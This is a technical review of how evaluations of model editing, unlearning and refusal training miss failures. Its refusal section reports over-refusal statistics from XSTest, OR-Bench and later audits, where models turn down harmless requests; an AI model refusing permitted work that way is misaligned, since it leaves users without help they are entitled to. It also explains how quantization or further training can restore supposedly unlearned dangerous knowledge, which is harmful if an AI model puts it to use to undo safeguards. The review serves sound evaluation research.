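Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and that each name is one token. The edited model wrongly starts with "William". Under teacher forcing, the test marks that token wrong but then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model predicts "Conrad". Given "Wilhelm Conrad", the model predicts "Röntgen", so it scores two out of three. In free generation, the model would have continued from its own "William", perhaps to "William Lawrence Bragg", and scored zero.

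The test adds the whole correct answer to the question and computes all three predictions in one pass, as Liu and colleagues explain. This also fixes the reply at three tokens, so the test never shows what the model would have written next.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such conveniences matter. The researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and edited models to correct their wrong answers. In their realistic test, they put an instruction before the question, let the model write freely until it stopped, and had another language model judge the reply.

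Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. Six editing methods, applied to Llama-2-7B-chat one edit at a time, averaged 38.5% on QAEdit. Fine-tuning did best at 61.1%, and GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, scored 1.2%. Harder questions explain little of the gap, because the averages also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

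To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8B. Averaged over five editing methods, the two most important changes lowered success by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Change to the test | Question alone | Question with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues from its own tokens, not the correct ones | 4 | 19 |
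| The model decides when to stop, instead of the test cutting it off at the correct length | 61 | 20 |

Teacher forcing in the narrow sense mattered little when the test prompt was identical to the editing prompt, because most models then produced the right first token without it. Letting the model continue past the answer lowered success far more. The fine-tuned model's success on bare questions fell from 100% to 20.2%, because it gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. One edited model, asked about April Fools' Day, correctly began with "April 1st" but then said the day "ends at noon on April 2nd".

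An application that uses only the first few words of a reply would avoid much of this problem, but a chatbot would not, because it shows users the whole reply.

The choice of test can also change which method looks best. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), MEMIT ranked first among the editors on CounterFact when models had to choose between fixed answers, but last under both of the other scoring methods.

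Yang and colleagues next made 1,000 edits in sequence and evaluated three models under realistic conditions. Success averaged about 9% across the six methods. Fine-tuning reached 40.5%, and the other five averaged under 3%. ROME scored 0.1% on each model even with the corrected code, so the good result on GPT-J in *Rebuilding ROME* did not carry over to these models and questions.

The standard test did detect some of these failures. ROME and MEMIT scored at most 11.4% on it, so anyone who ran it on a long sequence of edits would have seen that they had failed. But it overstated the success of methods that still partly worked. Fine-tuning scored 92.5% on Llama-3-8B when realistic success was 22.9%.

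Researchers have only partly changed how they evaluate edits. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (April 2026) describes teacher forcing as still widely used in editing evaluations. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) made free generation one of its core measures.

### Fine-tuning after an edit

A successful edit may also fail to last. Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it, but the usual tests are run before then. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared models before and after fine-tuning in 254 configurations. They made up to 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, which uses a second network to compute the weight changes. They then trained the models on reasoning or question-answering data unrelated to the edits. Some runs updated all the weights, while others used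 LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, or a variant called DoRA.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit lost an average of 38% of their edit success on ZsRE after full fine-tuning and about 29% after LoRA or DoRA. The largest fall under LoRA was on Llama 2, where AlphaEdit's success rate after 1,000 edits dropped from 93.2% to 50.5%. Some entries in the paper's tables contradict one another, so the small difference between LoRA and DoRA is not reliable.

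The averages hide large differences between models. Full fine-tuning lowered the success rate of 100 MEMIT edits from 99.1% to 98.0% in GPT-J, but from 86.0% to 22.7% in Llama 2. In a few cases success rose. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to make English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. They suspect that other edits in the batch had been suppressing the new answer.

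Fine-tuning can make some failed edits start working, so the change in the overall success rate understates how many edits were lost. Cheng and colleagues also count the edits that worked before fine-tuning and failed afterwards. For AlphaEdit on GPT-J and ZsRE, the highest share was 25.3%.

A model that loses an edit does not always return to its old answer. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model's answer was London. A test only for a return to "Paris" would have missed the loss of the edit.

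Cheng and colleagues found that training only the layers that the editor had not touched damaged edits more than training every layer, although they had expected it to preserve them. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 on CounterFact, success fell from 100% to 60.3% when they trained only the untouched layers and to 57.8% when they trained only the edited layers. It was 90.6% when they trained every layer. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each, which disrupts facts that the model stores across many layers.

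The study shows that a score taken right after editing is a poor guide to the model a developer releases. It does not show whether edits are more fragile than facts learned in the original training, since fine-tuning can disturb those too. Fine-tuning also removes too few malicious edits to serve as a way to clean a model. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely can similarly undo unlearning.

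### What perplexity misses

A perplexity threshold of 1,000 catches only severely damaged models. When Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits to Llama-2-7B with MEMIT for the *Butterfly Effect* study, the model's perplexity rose from 37 to about 100, far below that threshold. Yet its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%.

Lowering the threshold would catch that model but also flag models that have kept their general ability. After Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a gentle form of LoRA, perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0 but MMLU did not change. AlphaEdit raised perplexity to almost the same value, 30.7, but reduced the model's MMLU score to the level of random guessing.

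Perplexity also has the same limitation as teacher forcing, because it is always measured with the real preceding text. It can't reveal that a model would repeat itself or fail to stop when generating freely. It also wouldn't reliably show that fine-tuning had erased an edit, since one fact has almost no effect on an average over general text.

Anand found a subtler failure when testing how edited models weigh documents against their own memory. For questions about unedited facts, Anand gave each model a passage that agreed or disagreed with its memory and recorded how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other. In a sound model, strongly favoured answers are usually right, so an application can decline to answer when the preference is weak.

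After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the strength of the model's preference was a much worse guide to whether its decision was correct. This was measured by ranking decisions from strongest to weakest preference and averaging the error rate as more of them were included. The average rose by 0.10. MMLU was still 60.5% and perplexity was 11.5, neither of which looks alarming. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because random noise severe enough to cut MMLU from 62.75% to 37.25% raised the average by only 0.09.

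The harm also appeared in a fuller test, in which the models wrote answers after reading retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%. Every question came with one correct, one outdated and one misleading document, so the loss would probably be smaller where sources conflict less often.

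## Unlearning: scores that miss surviving knowledge and damage to mixed questions

Unlearning should leave a language model as if it had never trained on certain data. Researchers usually check this with two separate sets of questions. The model should fail those about the forgotten data and still answer those about other subjects. A model can pass both checks but still hold the forgotten knowledge in its weights, or fail an easy question that happens to mention a forgotten subject.

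### The unlearning objective

Most methods continue training the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

L(forget set) + α · L(retain set)

The first term falls as the model becomes less able to produce the forget set. The second term stays low as long as the model behaves as it did before on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two.

The simplest forget term is the average log-probability that the model gives to the text it should forget. Ordinary training raises this quantity, and unlearning minimises it. The method is called gradient ascent because it increases the usual training loss. The term has no minimum, because a probability can always move closer to zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, used gradient ascent without a retain term to make a model forget news articles. The model then scored 0 both on questions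 about those articles and on questions about the articles it should have kept.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. As Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, explain, it weakens the update for a passage that has already become much less likely than it was in the original model. In effect, it multiplies the gradient-ascent step for each passage by

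2 / (1 + (p₀/p)^β)

where p₀ is the passage's probability under the original model and p its probability now. The factor starts at 1. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it is down to 0.013 once the log-probability of the passage has dropped by 50. NPO still needs a retain term. This is usually either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty on KL divergence from the original model there.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations instead of output probabilities. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, describe its objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

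mean over forget set of ‖a(x) − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain set of ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖²

Here a(x) is the vector of activations in a chosen layer for input x, a₀(x) is the same vector in the original model, u is a random vector and c sets its length. The later layers therefore receive something close to noise when the text is about the forgotten subject, and should receive the same activations as before for other text.

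### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

| Benchmark | To forget | To keep | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 1%, 5% or 10% of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each | The other invented authors, real authors and world facts | Probability of the original answer; word overlap with it |
| MUSE | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter novels | Other BBC articles, or a Harry Potter fan wiki | Word-for-word continuation of a passage; answers to questions; signs that the text was in the training data |
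| WMDP | Expert questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for dangerous knowledge | General exam questions from MMLU | Multiple-choice accuracy |

TOFU tests unlearning on fictitious authors, so a model must first be trained on them. This makes it easy to train a second model without the authors to be forgotten and use it as the reference. MUSE also includes a retrained reference model. WMDP has none, because it is impractical to remove all the relevant science from a model's original training data and train it again from scratch.

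Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024. Of these, 82% used separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

### Questions that touch both sets

Thaker and colleagues then made small, harmless changes to the benchmarks' questions. On TOFU, they put two questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about one the model should remember. A model retrained without data on the forgotten authors correctly answered the second question and invented an answer to the first, as it should.

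The unlearned models tended to treat both questions alike. One model, trained by preference optimization to refuse questions about forgotten authors, refused the whole prompt. ECO uses a classifier to detect forgotten subjects and corrupts the prompt when it finds one. With ECO, the model often refused both questions, and in one example it answered both correctly. Both methods had scored well when the retain question was asked alone. Gradient ascent was steadier on the pairs but scored lower on single questions, so the usual test would have ranked it last of the three.

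On WMDP, the researchers replaced a random wrong answer in each multiple-choice retain question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. This term appears often in the text WMDP supplies for unlearning. They kept the right answer in its original position and left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", for which the new option might have been correct.

The original model, Zephyr-7B, generally did better after the swap, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% across MMLU. Thaker and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as close to random guessing, which fits if the drops are in percentage points. A variant of RMU with extra adversarial training did worse than guessing in every subject.

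On the unmodified questions, RMU had looked almost harmless, with 57.1% on MMLU against 58.1% for the original model. The damage was visible in the scores for individual subjects, where virology had fallen from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and computer security from 65% to 45%. MMLU covers so many subjects that these losses barely moved the average.

### Why separate sets cannot show this damage

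A system could answer normally except when it detects a forgotten subject, and then produce nonsense. If every forget question triggers the nonsense and no retain question does, the system gets a perfect score on both sets. A model that had lost only the forgotten facts would get the same scores. To tell the two apart, a tester needs questions that contain material from both sets.

Thaker and colleagues built a system much like this for TOFU. It searches each question and reply for the full name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with a refusal. It refused at least 99.7% of the forget questions and answered every retain question correctly, without changing any weights.

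ECO's classifier for WMDP had learned an even cruder shortcut. The testing software introduces each question by naming its topic, and the names of the retain topics often contain the word "college", while those of the forget topics do not. When the researchers removed this introduction in a test of ECO's first version, the classifier was right only 37% of the time.

RMU has no explicit detector, but its objective probably produces something similar. The objective trains the model to turn text about the forgotten subject into noise, and nothing limits this to questions that are really about that subject. The retain term can't correct this if the retain texts rarely mention the subject. CounterFact had the same gap, since its neighbour prompts rarely mentioned the edited subject.

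These experiments cover a handful of methods from 2024, so newer methods may show larger or smaller drops. But the benchmarks are still in use. Fang and colleagues tested their 2026 method on WMDP and MUSE, and Di Gennaro and colleagues tested theirs on TOFU and MUSE.

### Reworded answers

Forget scores can also be too favourable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used NPO to make a one-billion-weight Llama model forget 10% of TOFU's authors. Asked which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the original model answered that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

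The fact had survived, but the scores fell as if the model had forgotten most of it. Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, fell from 1.00 to 0.20 because the replies shared only "writes", "in" and "English". A third TOFU score, which compares true and false versions of the answer, fell from 0.63 to 0.34.

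They trace it to the fact that probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the original wording a probability of 0.60, a paraphrase 0.20 and everything else 0.20. If unlearning cuts the original wording to 0.06 and the rest grows in proportion, the paraphrase rises to 0.47. Li and colleagues argue that the freed probability goes mainly to replies that were already likely, many of which mean the same thing. Di Gennaro and colleagues make the related criticism that the usual forget terms specify what should become less likely but not what should replace it.

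Gradient ascent produced the opposite error. On another question, all three scores were 0, which looks like perfect forgetting, but the model had only repeated the word "always". A retrained model would have given a fluent but wrong answer.

Two replies can't show how common either problem is. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model rate replies from 0 to 5, separately on how natural they were and how far they differed from the original answer. Their own method penalises both the original answer and the replies that the model being trained would otherwise be most confident in.

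An unlearned model can also still answer questions that depend on a fact indirectly. For example, it may fail to give a person's nationality but correctly name the continent their country is in. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting as the share of its original accuracy that a model lost on direct questions and on six kinds of indirect ones.

Even for the same model and method, results varied widely by type of question. One method trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, then subtracts the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B, it removed 59.0% of the accuracy on direct questions, 63.5% on questions that chain two facts together, and only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Another method removed 78.6% on questions answered by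 elimination but only 21.0% on direct ones, so no single type of question was hardest for every method. A model may also fail an indirect question because unlearning has weakened its reasoning, which Qian and colleagues measured separately.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

Before releasing a model, developers often compress it by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.337 to 0.342, rounding to the nearest 0.1 would turn both values into 0.3 and erase the change.

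In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, the step for a block of weights is the largest absolute value in the block divided by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits per weight. The step is an eighth of the largest value at 4 bits and a 128th at 8 bits, so 4-bit rounding is 16 times coarser. Unlearning usually changes weights very little, because larger changes damage the rest of the model. MUSE used a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B.

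Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on MUSE. These are the scores for continuing passages from the Harry Potter novels word for word, where 100 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 |
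| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |

At full precision, the model trained with gradient ascent and a KL penalty was almost level with the retrained model, but after rounding to 4 bits it was much closer to the original. Across the methods with a retain term, models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and this rose to 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, and two more advanced 4-bit schemes gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

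Rounding also reversed some of the damage from unlearning. On the news data, the model trained to unlearn using gradient ascent with a KL penalty scored 23.1 on questions about articles it should still have known. After 4-bit rounding, it scored 45.8, close to the rounded original model's 48.2. This suggests that rounding moved the whole model back towards its state before unlearning.

A later paper, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), reports that rounding raises the share of knowledge kept on the news data from about 13% to 54%, which sounds less serious. The 54% matches the word-for-word scores of the rounded unlearned models divided by the original model's score at full precision. But rounding alone cuts the original's score from 58.4 to 34.2, and dividing by that lower score gives a share of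 92%.

Small changes being lost to rounding can't be the whole explanation. If weights are spread evenly between rounding points 0.1 apart, changing each weight by 0.005 leaves about 95% of them at the same rounded value and moves the other 5% to the next one, a full 0.1 away. The average change is still 0.005, so the share of weights that stay the same doesn't show how much forgetting will survive.

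Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their finding that the forget loss rises steeply around the unlearned weights while the retain loss is much flatter. Forgetting therefore holds only in a narrow region around those weights, and rounding changes all the weights enough to move the model out of it.

### Methods built to withstand rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, a remedy that uses a higher learning rate but changes only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty, it lowered the 4-bit word-for-word score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. The score for retained knowledge also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

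The MUSE retention score missed serious damage when SURE was combined with gradient ascent and retain training. At full precision, that score rose from 44.2 to 49.3. But the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common falsehoods, fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and its score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 6.7 to 0. The retention questions came from the Harry Potter fan wiki, which the method had trained on heavily.

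The 2026 method from Wang and colleagues imitates rounding during training, but only on the weights where it would most disturb forgetting. It also limits updates to layers that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. These are the 4-bit scores for answering questions about the news articles:

| 4-bit model | Forgotten articles | Retained articles |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 36.0 | 46.5 |
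| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| The same with SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| The same with the method of Wang and colleagues | 33.0 | 38.9 |

The new method scores slightly below the retrained model on the forgotten articles. It keeps more useful knowledge than SURE does, but still scores 7.6 points below the retrained model on this measure.

In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) use LoRA, which allows a higher learning rate, and merge its added matrices into the model before rounding. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty on the novels, LoRA raised the 4-bit retention score from 44.1 to 50.3.

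Their evidence that LoRA prevents recovery is weaker because their models trained without LoRA hardly recovered anything. Without LoRA, the same method's word-for-word score was 0 both before and after rounding, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it rose from 13.0 to 75.6. Most of the other forget scores fell at 4 bits. In several cases, unlearning had not worked well even before rounding. For example, NPO with retain training still scored 54.6. How much knowledge rounding restores evidently depends on the training settings, so the 83% average does not describe unlearning in general.

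In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) also concentrate larger changes in a few layers. They start with the layers where the forget gradient is largest relative to the retain gradient and add more layers only if the model has not forgotten enough. They report less memorisation after 4-bit rounding than with competing methods, but do not claim a formal guarantee of erasure.

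The method does not beat SURE on every measure. In the paper's main TOFU comparison using gradient ascent on a one-billion-weight Llama model, it left more memorisation than SURE (29.6 against 20.8 on a 100-point scale) but preserved more useful knowledge (24.2 against 19.8).

### Recovery after training on unrelated data

Further training can also bring back what a model appeared to have forgotten. If the new data contains the forgotten material, the model may be learning it again. Recovery after training on unrelated data is better evidence that the knowledge survived.

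Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied this in two-layer networks, which are far simpler than language models. Each network learns a logical formula made of clauses, for example answering yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if another set of four is. The networks are small enough that the researchers could read the clauses directly from the weights.

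They made the networks stop detecting one clause, then trained them only on data about the other clauses, for up to 60 passes. They counted the clause as recovered if a network again detected at least 80% of the cases that satisfied it.

| Erasure method | Networks that recovered | Median passes to recovery | Distance between old and new clause weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 37 | 0.000 to 0.002 |
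| Subtracting a task vector | 83% | 14 | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Distillation | 0% | – | 0.989 to 1.013 |

The distance is 0 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Gradient ascent and task vectors left the encoding of the clause almost unchanged. Distillation, which trains a student network to copy the original using only data without the unwanted clause, produced a different encoding.

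The 80% criterion ignores false alarms, so a network that had started answering yes too often could pass it. Such a bias probably does not explain the results, because distilled networks trained on the same data did not recover, and in the task-vector networks the weights moved almost exactly along the line of the original erasure. Random drift would have moved them in many directions. Kodama and colleagues suggest that different clauses share features, so training on one can restore another. They have not yet tested whether large language models recover for the same reason.

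### Looking for knowledge inside the model

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a depth score that tests for surviving knowledge without further training. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. The method uses the original model, a model retrained without the forget set, and the unlearned model.

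The first stage locates the layers where the original model holds the knowledge. The researchers give this model a question and the correct answer and record the log-probability of the answer. They then replace the model's activations in one layer, at the positions where it predicts the answer, with those from the retrained model. If the log-probability drops, that layer held something the retrained model lacks. They repeat this for every layer and keep those where the drop, D₁, is more than 0.05.

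In the second stage, they do the same with activations from the unlearned model, which gives a drop D₂ for each layer. If unlearning removed the knowledge, D₂ should be about as large as D₁. If the original model can still work out the answer from the unlearned model's activations, D₂ should be near zero. The score for a question is

Σ D₁ · r / Σ D₁, where r = D₂/D₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1

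with both sums running over the layers kept in the first stage. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that the unlearned model has as little of it as the retrained one. The final figure is the average over all questions.

In one example, a model had learned by preference optimization to answer "I don't know" instead of its original answer, "historical fiction". At layer 13, D₁ was 1.299 and D₂ was 0.299, so r was 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, meaning that the model still had most of the knowledge. The logit lens, an older technique that decodes a middle layer's activations directly into words, gave 0.801 for the same example, which suggests that most of the knowledge was gone. Lee and colleagues argue that unlearning can shift activations into a form that direct decoding misreads but the original model's later layers can still use.

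They checked the score on models trained without 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set. For models with one billion weights, the scores were 0.002, 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. The last is 1 by construction, because that model is the reference, but the two middle values show that the score tracks how much of the forget set was left out of training.

Ordinary training on "I don't know" answers barely affected what the model held internally. One such model scored 0.076 over 361 questions. The 21 yes-or-no questions among them averaged 0.624, and every other type averaged below 0.05. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a yes or no but is unrelated to a name or book title, so training changes only what the model outputs.

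The depth score ranked first in their comparison of 20 metrics on models whose condition was already known, but they have tested it only on TOFU and on short factual answers. It also needs a retrained model, although the second stage alone ranked 150 unlearned models almost identically. The score cannot exceed 1, so it does not show whether unlearning went too far.

### Matching the test to the goal

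*Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) lists privacy law, copyright disputes and toxic output among the reasons for unlearning. The right test depends on whether a developer wants to hide an output, delete the influence of data or prevent relearning.

If a publisher only wants a chatbot to stop reciting its novels, a word-for-word score is a reasonable test, provided the developer runs it on the model users get, after any rounding. A filter on the replies may be enough, and Thaker and colleagues accept that filters can work well in practice. If the aim is to hide a private fact, the test must also catch paraphrases and indirect questions. In both cases, the developer needs mixed questions to measure how much harmless use the fix blocks.

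Someone who asks a company to delete their data wants its influence gone from the model, even if no user would ever see it. The standard is a model retrained without that data, so a lower forget score is not always better. In the MUSE tests, the retrained model scored 28.9 on questions about the Harry Potter novels, because it was still trained on the fan wiki, which covers much of the same material. Gradient ascent with retain training scored 2.9, which is 26 points below the target.

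Forgetting too much can reveal what someone wanted deleted. MUSE's privacy score is based on how easily an outsider could tell that a text was in the training data. It is 0 for the retrained model, and on the news data it was −99.8 for the original model. After gradient ascent with retain training, it was +87.1, because the model now assigned suspiciously low probability to the forgotten articles. The depth score helps check deletion by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, but it would not detect this overshoot.

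A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model may also want to stop others from teaching it again, but even complete removal does not guarantee this. In the experiments by Kodama and colleagues, the distilled networks had lost the original encoding, but they learned the missing clause in a median of 17 passes when trained on it, compared with 7 for networks that had undergone gradient ascent.

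Lee and colleagues suggest that a high depth score could replace separate tests of rounding and retraining, because the score changes little under either. But a stable score does not show how quickly the model could relearn the material. Measuring that requires retraining the model and comparing its learning speed with that of a model that never had the knowledge.

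## Refusal training: safety scores that miss refusals of harmless requests

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests. Its typical failure is over-refusal, in which the model also turns down harmless ones. A common check measures how many harmful prompts the model refuses and how well it does on general tests such as MMLU. Neither part includes harmless requests that look harmful, so a model can do well on both and still refuse many of them. Researchers have built tests out of such requests since 2023, but those tests also have gaps.

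### What refusal training rewards

For a harmful request q and a refusal with tokens r₁ to rₙ, standard refusal training minimises

L = −Σ ln P(rᵢ | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

averaged over the training examples, as *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) explains. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce each token of the refusal. Harmless requests do not appear in it at all. The ordinary instructions that developers usually mix in rarely look dangerous. A crude rule such as "refuse anything that mentions killing" can therefore fit the training data about as well as a rule that depends on what the user means. Röttger and colleagues suspect that models learn rules of the crude kind because words like "killing" occur mostly in unsafe contexts in safety data.

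An experiment by Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, shows how little the usual scores reveal about this. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. In one version, the response to each harmful request was a stock apology followed by reasons for refusing. In the other, it was the reasons alone. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Apology and reasons | Reasons only |
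|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests, AdvBench | 2% | 2% |
| Complied with harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct | 2% | 6% |
| Average on six general benchmarks | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| Complied with harmless prompts, XSTest | 39% | 71% |

A developer who saw only the first three rows would slightly prefer the first model, which failed to properly answer 61% of the harmless prompts. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with XSTest compliance of 49% and 75%.

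Kim and Kim conclude that the stock apology encourages a model to react to surface cues. Moving the apology from the beginning of the response to the end raised Llama's compliance with harmless prompts from 39% to 60%. Training on reasons that named the requested act raised that compliance to 80%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 5% or below.

### XSTest

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use an ambiguous word in its harmless sense, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others apply a violent verb to a harmless target, set a crime in a video game, or ask about a historical event. The researchers read every reply and separated full refusals from partial ones. In a partial refusal, a model might decline to help with killing time at an airport but then suggest ways to pass the time.

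They also tested some models with and without a safety-minded system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. The first number in each cell is the share of full refusals and the second the share of partial ones:

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
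| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2.0% | 97.5% + 2.0% |

GPT-4 and both versions of Llama 2 each fully or partly refused at least 99.5% of unsafe prompts, so their scores on those prompts are almost the same. On safe prompts, GPT-4 fully or partly refused 8.4%, while the two versions of Llama 2 refused 59.6% and 29.6%. Meta dropped Llama 2's original system prompt after an early version of this study and other criticism.

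XSTest's prompts are short, simple questions in English. Röttger and colleagues warn that the test can reveal specific weaknesses in a model but can't establish that it is strong in general. Newer models soon did well on the test. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of the safe prompts properly.

### OR-Bench and the correlation of 0.89

Cui and colleagues generated their prompts automatically. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five prompts that should be safe but still look risky. They kept the 80,000 rewritten prompts that a majority of three other models classified as safe. They then added about 600 harmful prompts and picked out a hard subset of around 1,000 safe prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

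Refusal rates on the hard subset ranged from 3.0% for Llama-3.1-70B to 99.8% for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 6.7%. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard subset, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means the two rankings agree completely).

This figure correlates two refusal rates, one on harmful prompts and one on harmless prompts. A model that is more reluctant than another to answer anything will rank higher on both. The correlation is therefore good evidence that a refusal rate on harmful prompts cannot distinguish better judgement from greater reluctance, but it doesn't show that a safe model has to over-refuse. Later papers often cite the figure instead as a correlation between safety and over-refusal. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) does so and adds that the trade-off appears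 structural.

The hard subset also exaggerates how often models over-refuse, because Cui and colleagues chose its prompts because models had refused them. They acknowledge this in a footnote and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

Some of the refusals may be correct, because some of the prompts that passed the models' vote may be harmful. When the researchers compared the votes with expert labels, the vote had wrongly passed 16% of the harmful prompts. They calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. That would be about 1,400 prompts in the full set, more than the hard subset contains. Leading models are especially likely to refuse these prompts.

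Developers can also shift a model's refusals without further training, by steering the model or using a system prompt. Cui and colleagues told four models to be both helpful and safe, and the resulting increase in refusals of harmless prompts varied widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20% more harmful prompts but only 10% more harmless ones.

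Developers' reports from that period are hard to compare because the companies chose different tests. Meta evaluated Llama 3 on private datasets instead of XSTest. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 over-refused less than its predecessor, and the OR-Bench results were consistent with this: Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard subset, while Claude 2.1 refused 99.8%. But Opus still refused far more than most other models.

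### A 2026 audit that found no correlation

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found a seemingly opposite result. They tested 21 models with downloadable weights, mostly from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 generation, on four benchmarks that included XSTest and OR-Bench. The correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones was −0.03. If safer models always refused more harmless prompts, the correlation would be strongly negative.

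These are four of the models on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The results for Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B fit a trade-off between the two measures. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, and Airavata-7B, a model from India, did badly on both.

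The two studies' headline numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. If a model replies to a harmful request with a warning or harmless general information, that is a safety failure by the first measure but not by the second. The audit also included small regional models that may have had less safety training.

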